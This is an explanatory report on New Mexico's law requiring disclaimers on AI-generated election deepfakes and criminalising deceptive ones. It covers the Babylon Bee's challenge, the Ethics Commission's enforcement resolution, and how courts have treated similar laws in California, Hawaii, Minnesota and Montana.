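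A lack of past enforcement matters because a federal court can hear a pre-enforcement challenge only if the plaintiff faces a credible threat of enforcement. When The Bee sued, the New Mexico State Ethics Commission had not ruled out acting against it. Ten days later, on 21 August, the Commission adopted *Resolution No. 2026-12* (2026), in which it disavowed enforcing the disclaimer rule against an advertisement unless someone makes a campaign, coordinated or independent expenditure for it. The resolution describes such an advertisement as one that both refers to a candidate or ballot question and is made to support or oppose one.

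The resolution cites Torrez's opinion on satire but does not exempt satire. If The Bee paid to promote a video ridiculing a candidate shortly before an election, the Commission could decide that the video was meant to oppose the candidate and treat the payment as an independent expenditure. The Bee already buys online advertising that reaches New Mexico, and its complaint states that it wants its satire to prompt people to act, "including through voting". An unpaid post is safer, but the resolution doesn't specify whether the cost of producing the video would count as an expenditure.

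The promise also covers material that isn't satire. If, 120 days before an election, a volunteer posted a realistic fake video of a candidate confessing to bribery and spent nothing on it, the Commission would not enforce the disclaimer rule, and the distribution ban would not yet apply. The resolution therefore leaves some paid satirists exposed to enforcement while giving up civil enforcement against some of the deceptive posts that worried legislators.

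The resolution's introductory statements also describe all the disclaimer provisions as applying to advertisements above the Act's $1,000 spending threshold, but the AI requirement has no threshold. The promise itself doesn't mention the figure. Someone who spends $200 on an AI attack advertisement therefore can't be sure whether the Commission would act.

The resolution also does not affect the distribution ban or bind prosecutors. If the Act's general criminal section covers a missing disclaimer, a district attorney could still charge a satirist who knowingly left one off. Torrez's opinion makes such a case unlikely to succeed, and it would be surprising if his own office brought one. But The Bee has sued only the Commission's members, so an injunction against them would not directly stop a district attorney either.

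The resolution may not end the lawsuit. Courts generally judge a plaintiff's right to sue by the facts on the day of filing, when the Commission had made no promise. A later promise can make a case moot, but judges are wary of promises the defendant could withdraw, and the Commission could repeal its resolution by another vote. The Babylon Bee also says the law threatens it even if the Commission does nothing, because social media platforms require users to obey applicable law and could remove its accounts. Only the Legislature can change the text, and according to the complaint, the Commission's legislative priorities for 2025 included no changes to the disputed provisions.

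### The case and the enforcement record so far

The latest known update on the case is from 5 October 2026, when the Commission's executive director briefed a legislative committee. Farris (2026), in *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases*, reported that The Bee's request for a preliminary injunction and the Commission's motion to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction were both pending before Judge David Urias. If Urias grants the Commission's motion, the case could end without a ruling on free speech. The dispute may continue after Thomson's retention election in November, because The Bee plans to make AI satire about other New Mexico candidates.

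A ruling for The Bee could affect the distribution ban even though the lawsuit doesn't challenge it. The Bee asks the court to declare the definition of materially deceptive media unconstitutional, and the ban depends on that definition. A narrower ruling, limited to satire or to the disclaimer requirement, would leave the ban intact.

There is little public information about how the New Mexico State Ethics Commission has used the law against advertisements that aren't satire. Its published list of resolutions shows that it authorised civil action under the Campaign Reporting Act seven times between 2024 and the summer of 2026. The resolutions' titles do not identify the advertisers or the provisions involved, so it is unclear whether any of those cases concerned AI.

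A recent Commission case under a different law suggests how slow civil enforcement can be. Farris described advertisements by a group called Elevate New Mexico that urged people to support an air quality permit for a proposed data centre. Public comments on the permit closed on 2 March 2026. The Commission sued the group in April for refusing to disclose its funding, and the group disclosed it under a settlement in August, five months after comments had closed. A similar delay over a deepfake released in October would last well past election day.

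## How does the law compare with those of other states?

New Mexico was the sixth state to pass a law on deepfakes in election campaigns. Public Citizen's March 2024 press release, *Indiana and New Mexico Enact New Anti-Deepfake Laws; Dozens More To Come*, lists the five earlier states as Texas, Minnesota, California, Washington and Michigan. It counts Indiana as the seventh because the governor there signed a similar bill the week after Lujan Grisham signed HB 182. Pluribus News' *Deepfake election bills cruise through legislatures* also put New Mexico sixth. Legislators in 38 states introduced bills on the subject that session, and bills in Utah, Wisconsin, Florida and Oregon were awaiting a governor's signature.

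By June 2026, more than thirty states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising, according to the alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most of these laws require disclaimers. Others, such as those of Texas and Maryland, ban realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and a few states let people sue over unauthorised use of their voice or likeness. The alert lists New Mexico among the disclaimer states, a category that doesn't reflect the criminal provision in New Mexico's law.

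Federal races still have no equivalent, as Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write one. It said that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for an opposing candidate applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

### What other states prohibit

Texas's 2019 law covers only video. Minnesota passed a wider ban in 2023, which Brown (2024) described in *Minnesota 'Acting as a Ministry of Truth' With Anti-Deep Fake Law* for the libertarian magazine Reason. California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191 both date from 2024. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* gives the period that AB 2839 covered, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the main terms of Act 191. The table shows the laws as written,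 but courts have since ruled against California's and Hawaii's.

| | New Mexico | Texas | Minnesota | California (AB 2839) | Hawaii (Act 191) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label or ban | Label on advertisements; crime to distribute without one | Ban | Ban | Ban, with a label option for some speakers | Ban on unlabelled advertisements |
| Technology | AI only | Any, but only video | Any technical means | Any digital creation or editing | Certain digital technologies |
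| Period | Label: all year. Crime: 90 days before an election | 30 days before an election | 90 days before a party nominating convention; from the start of absentee voting before primaries and general elections | 120 days before an election; in some cases 60 days after | February to the general election, in even years |
| State of mind | Label: none. Crime: knows it is false and intends to change votes by misleading people | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knows or recklessly ignores that it is a deepfake; intends to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge and malice | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes |
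| Satire | Exempt only with a label | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt only with a label | No exemption |
| Penalties | Label: up to $1,000 per violation. Crime: jail, and a felony on the second conviction | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for a first offence; loss of nomination or office | Damages and legal costs | Criminal and civil penalties |
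| Who can go to court | The state; under the crime, also the person shown, injured candidates and voter groups, for an injunction | Prosecutors | Prosecutors; the person shown and injured candidates, for an injunction | The state and anyone who received the material | The state and private parties |

The other four laws apply only during set periods around elections. New Mexico combines a disclaimer rule that applies all year, whatever the advertiser intended, with a crime that applies only in the ninety days before an election and requires proof of deliberate deception. This makes practical sense because a campaign that carelessly leaves off a label in March risks a civil penalty, while the heavier punishment is for someone who knowingly tries to mislead voters shortly before they vote. However, it is unclear whether leaving off a label is itself a misdemeanor, which makes the division between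 the two penalties less clear.

New Mexico's disclaimer rule also covers depictions that nobody would believe. Minnesota, California and Hawaii limited their laws to media that a reasonable person could believe is real. Brown argues that Minnesota's law could make even an absurd image criminal, such as a fake picture of a pregnant Kamala Harris in Donald Trump's arms, but the definition she quotes covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe. Her criticism fits New Mexico's law better, because an equally absurd AI image of a candidate for governor would need a label there.

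California was stricter than New Mexico about deepfakes that candidates published of themselves. AB 2839 required a disclaimer on them, whereas New Mexico requires no label if the person shown consents.

### California's ban and its label for satire

Federal district judges have ruled against deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. All three states are in the Ninth Circuit, so the judges had to follow that appeals court's precedents. New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit. Judge Urias, who is hearing The Babylon Bee's case, can adopt the other judges' reasoning but doesn't have to.

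The California case began when Christopher Kohls, who posts online as Mr Reagan, made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. Fifteen days later, Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). California did not appeal the injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a web page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

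Mendez gave his final judgment in August 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but he objected to how the law did so. It penalised fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also let candidates and broadcasters publish deceptive media if they labelled it, while denying most other people that option.

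He thought California had less restrictive alternatives. The state could rely on defamation law, pay for public education or encourage fact-checking. It could also pass a narrower law against false statements about when, where and how to vote, or against false speech that actually interferes with voters.

Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and put off other voters. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position.

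California's disclaimer for satire failed partly because of its size. The disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in text at least as large as any other in it. On Kohls's video, it would have filled the frame. In 2024, Mendez held that a label this large would fail even exacting scrutiny. In 2025, he added that mandatory labels on non-commercial speech face strict scrutiny, and that a disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but he replied that the rule would still single out satire for labelling and leave more harmful fakes unlabelled.

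New Mexico can argue that its law differs on several of these points. The label's text only has to be easily readable, so it wouldn't cover the screen. The law requires a label on both serious and satirical advertisements, and on unauthorised fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that attack one. Its audio rule, which requires a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes, is almost identical to one that Mendez initially left in force and called reasonable on its face. He struck that rule down with the rest in 2025 because it applied only to candidates who portray themselves, a problem New Mexico's version does not have.

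The decision on which test applies is a greater threat to New Mexico's law. Torrez defended the state's disclaimer by comparing it to the campaign finance disclosures in *Citizens United*, but Mendez rejected the same comparison when California made it. If Urias agrees with Mendez, New Mexico would have to justify the label under strict scrutiny for every advertisement.

The ruling also creates a problem for New Mexico's distribution ban, even though the ban requires intent to mislead. California argued that lies meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause a legally recognised harm. Mendez answered that, under *Alvarez*, intent to deceive isn't enough to remove First Amendment protection. Fraud also requires that someone relied on the lie or was injured by it. New Mexico's ban, like AB 2839, requires only that harm be "reasonably likely". But New Mexico lets fewer kinds of private plaintiffs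 sue, and they can't claim damages. California let anyone who received a deepfake sue for damages, which Mendez thought invited malicious lawsuits.

Mendez held that AB 2839 was unconstitutional in all its applications, not just against satire. But his final order protects only Kohls, The Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, from enforcement by California.

Earlier that month, he struck down a companion law on a different ground. That law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to block deceptive election content. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case has little bearing on New Mexico, which doesn't require platforms to remove anything.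 Section 230 could matter if the Commission sued a platform over a customer's paid advertisement, but New Mexico's law already protects platforms that tell buyers about the disclaimer.

### Hawaii's ban on unlabelled deepfakes

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to New Mexico's distribution ban than California's law was, because it let anyone avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park still applied strict scrutiny when she ruled for The Bee in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on 30 January 2026. She reasoned that the law restricted speech because of its content and went beyond defamation and fraud, since it required only a risk of harm. Her ruling weakens Torrez's argument that New Mexico's law deserves a more lenient test because it lets people publish anything with a label.

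The Hawaii case tested the alternatives that The Bee now proposes in New Mexico. The state's expert said that realistic deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. The Bee's expert replied that written misinformation also spreads quickly, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced its circulation. The experts largely agreed on education. The state's expert accepted that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching media literacy would take more resources. Park held that a state can't justify restricting speech on the ground that it is cheaper.

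Hawaii also conceded that defamation law already covers much of what the Act restricted, and the Act's legislative history didn't show whether legislators had considered other options. If New Mexico's law faced strict scrutiny, the state would need better evidence than Hawaii offered. It could point to the Secretary of State's education campaign, but it would have to explain why the campaign wasn't enough.

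Park also found Hawaii's recklessness standard vague, because speakers had to guess how much risk a video posed to a candidate's reputation or prospects. New Mexico's distribution ban avoids some of this difficulty by requiring knowledge and an intent to mislead. Distributors would still have to estimate whether the material was "reasonably likely" to succeed, but those without that intent are unlikely to be liable if they estimate wrongly.

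The disclaimer rule compares less well. It requires no intent, recklessness or harm, and a reference to a candidate is enough to trigger it, whereas Hawaii's law covered only advertisements that took a side on a candidate or ballot question.

In ruling against the California and Hawaii laws, Judges Mendez and Park objected to the laws' effect on political speech in general, so *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* is too narrow in attributing the defeats to a lack of satire exemptions. Park's reasoning, as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes it, doesn't depend on The Bee's work being funny. A real exemption for satire would answer Torrez's main doubt about New Mexico's law, but it might not satisfy a judge who agreed with Mendez and Park.

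### Minnesota's ban remains in force

Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but no court has found it constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who shares political memes, challenged it in 2024. The law looks harder to defend than New Mexico's in two respects. People can't avoid liability by adding a label, and the law requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, but not an intent to mislead.

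On 9 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited sixteen months after the law passed to ask for a preliminary injunction, which the court thought undercut her claim of urgency. The court did not decide the free-speech question.

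The Commission could make the same argument about delay. The Bee sued 29 months after Lujan Grisham signed HB 182, nearly twice as long as Franson waited. The Bee could answer that its dispute with New Mexico became urgent only when it made the Thomson video. Even if Urias denied a temporary order because of the delay, The Bee could still win the case.

### Montana's disclosure rule

The Montana ruling is the most relevant to New Mexico's disclaimer rule. Montana passed Senate Bill 25 in 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it much as Chasey had defended HB 182. "It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

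Montana's law bars campaigns from running certain AI-generated ads without a disclaimer within sixty days of an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). It applies to ads that depict a candidate or party and are meant to damage their reputation or otherwise deceive voters.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee sent mailers with AI-generated images of state legislators. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by his lawyers, describes images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, which symbolised bills they had supported. Another mailer criticised a candidate's vote for higher fuel taxes by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Three candidates complained to Montana's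 Commissioner of Political Practices. Such images can be hard to classify as deepfakes or cartoons, because few voters would believe the petrol pump image was real, but someone could mistake a picture of a legislator with a flag for a photograph.

On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's law probably violates the First Amendment. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), an opinion piece for the conservative site PJ Media, attributes the ruling to concerns about viewpoint discrimination. That would fit the law's text, which singles out depictions meant to injure a candidate's reputation. The order is preliminary and covers only Bartel and his committee, so the state can still enforce the law against others.

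The ruling shows that a law can fail even if it only requires a label. But if viewpoint discrimination was the main problem, New Mexico has a better defence, because its disclaimer rule doesn't distinguish between praise and attack. The Bee would have to persuade Urias that the exemption for media made with consent creates that distinction in practice.

Montana also tried to end the dispute before Judge Watters could rule. Shortly before the August hearing, the commissioner conceded that the mailers were protected satire and said the complaints should be dismissed, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Watters ruled anyway, finding that the complaints and the commissioner's actions during the primary gave Bartel legitimate reasons to fear enforcement, Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court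 blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

Watters's decision suggests that the promise New Mexico's Commission made after The Bee sued may not be enough to end that case. But Bartel had already faced three complaints, while New Mexico had taken no action against The Bee.
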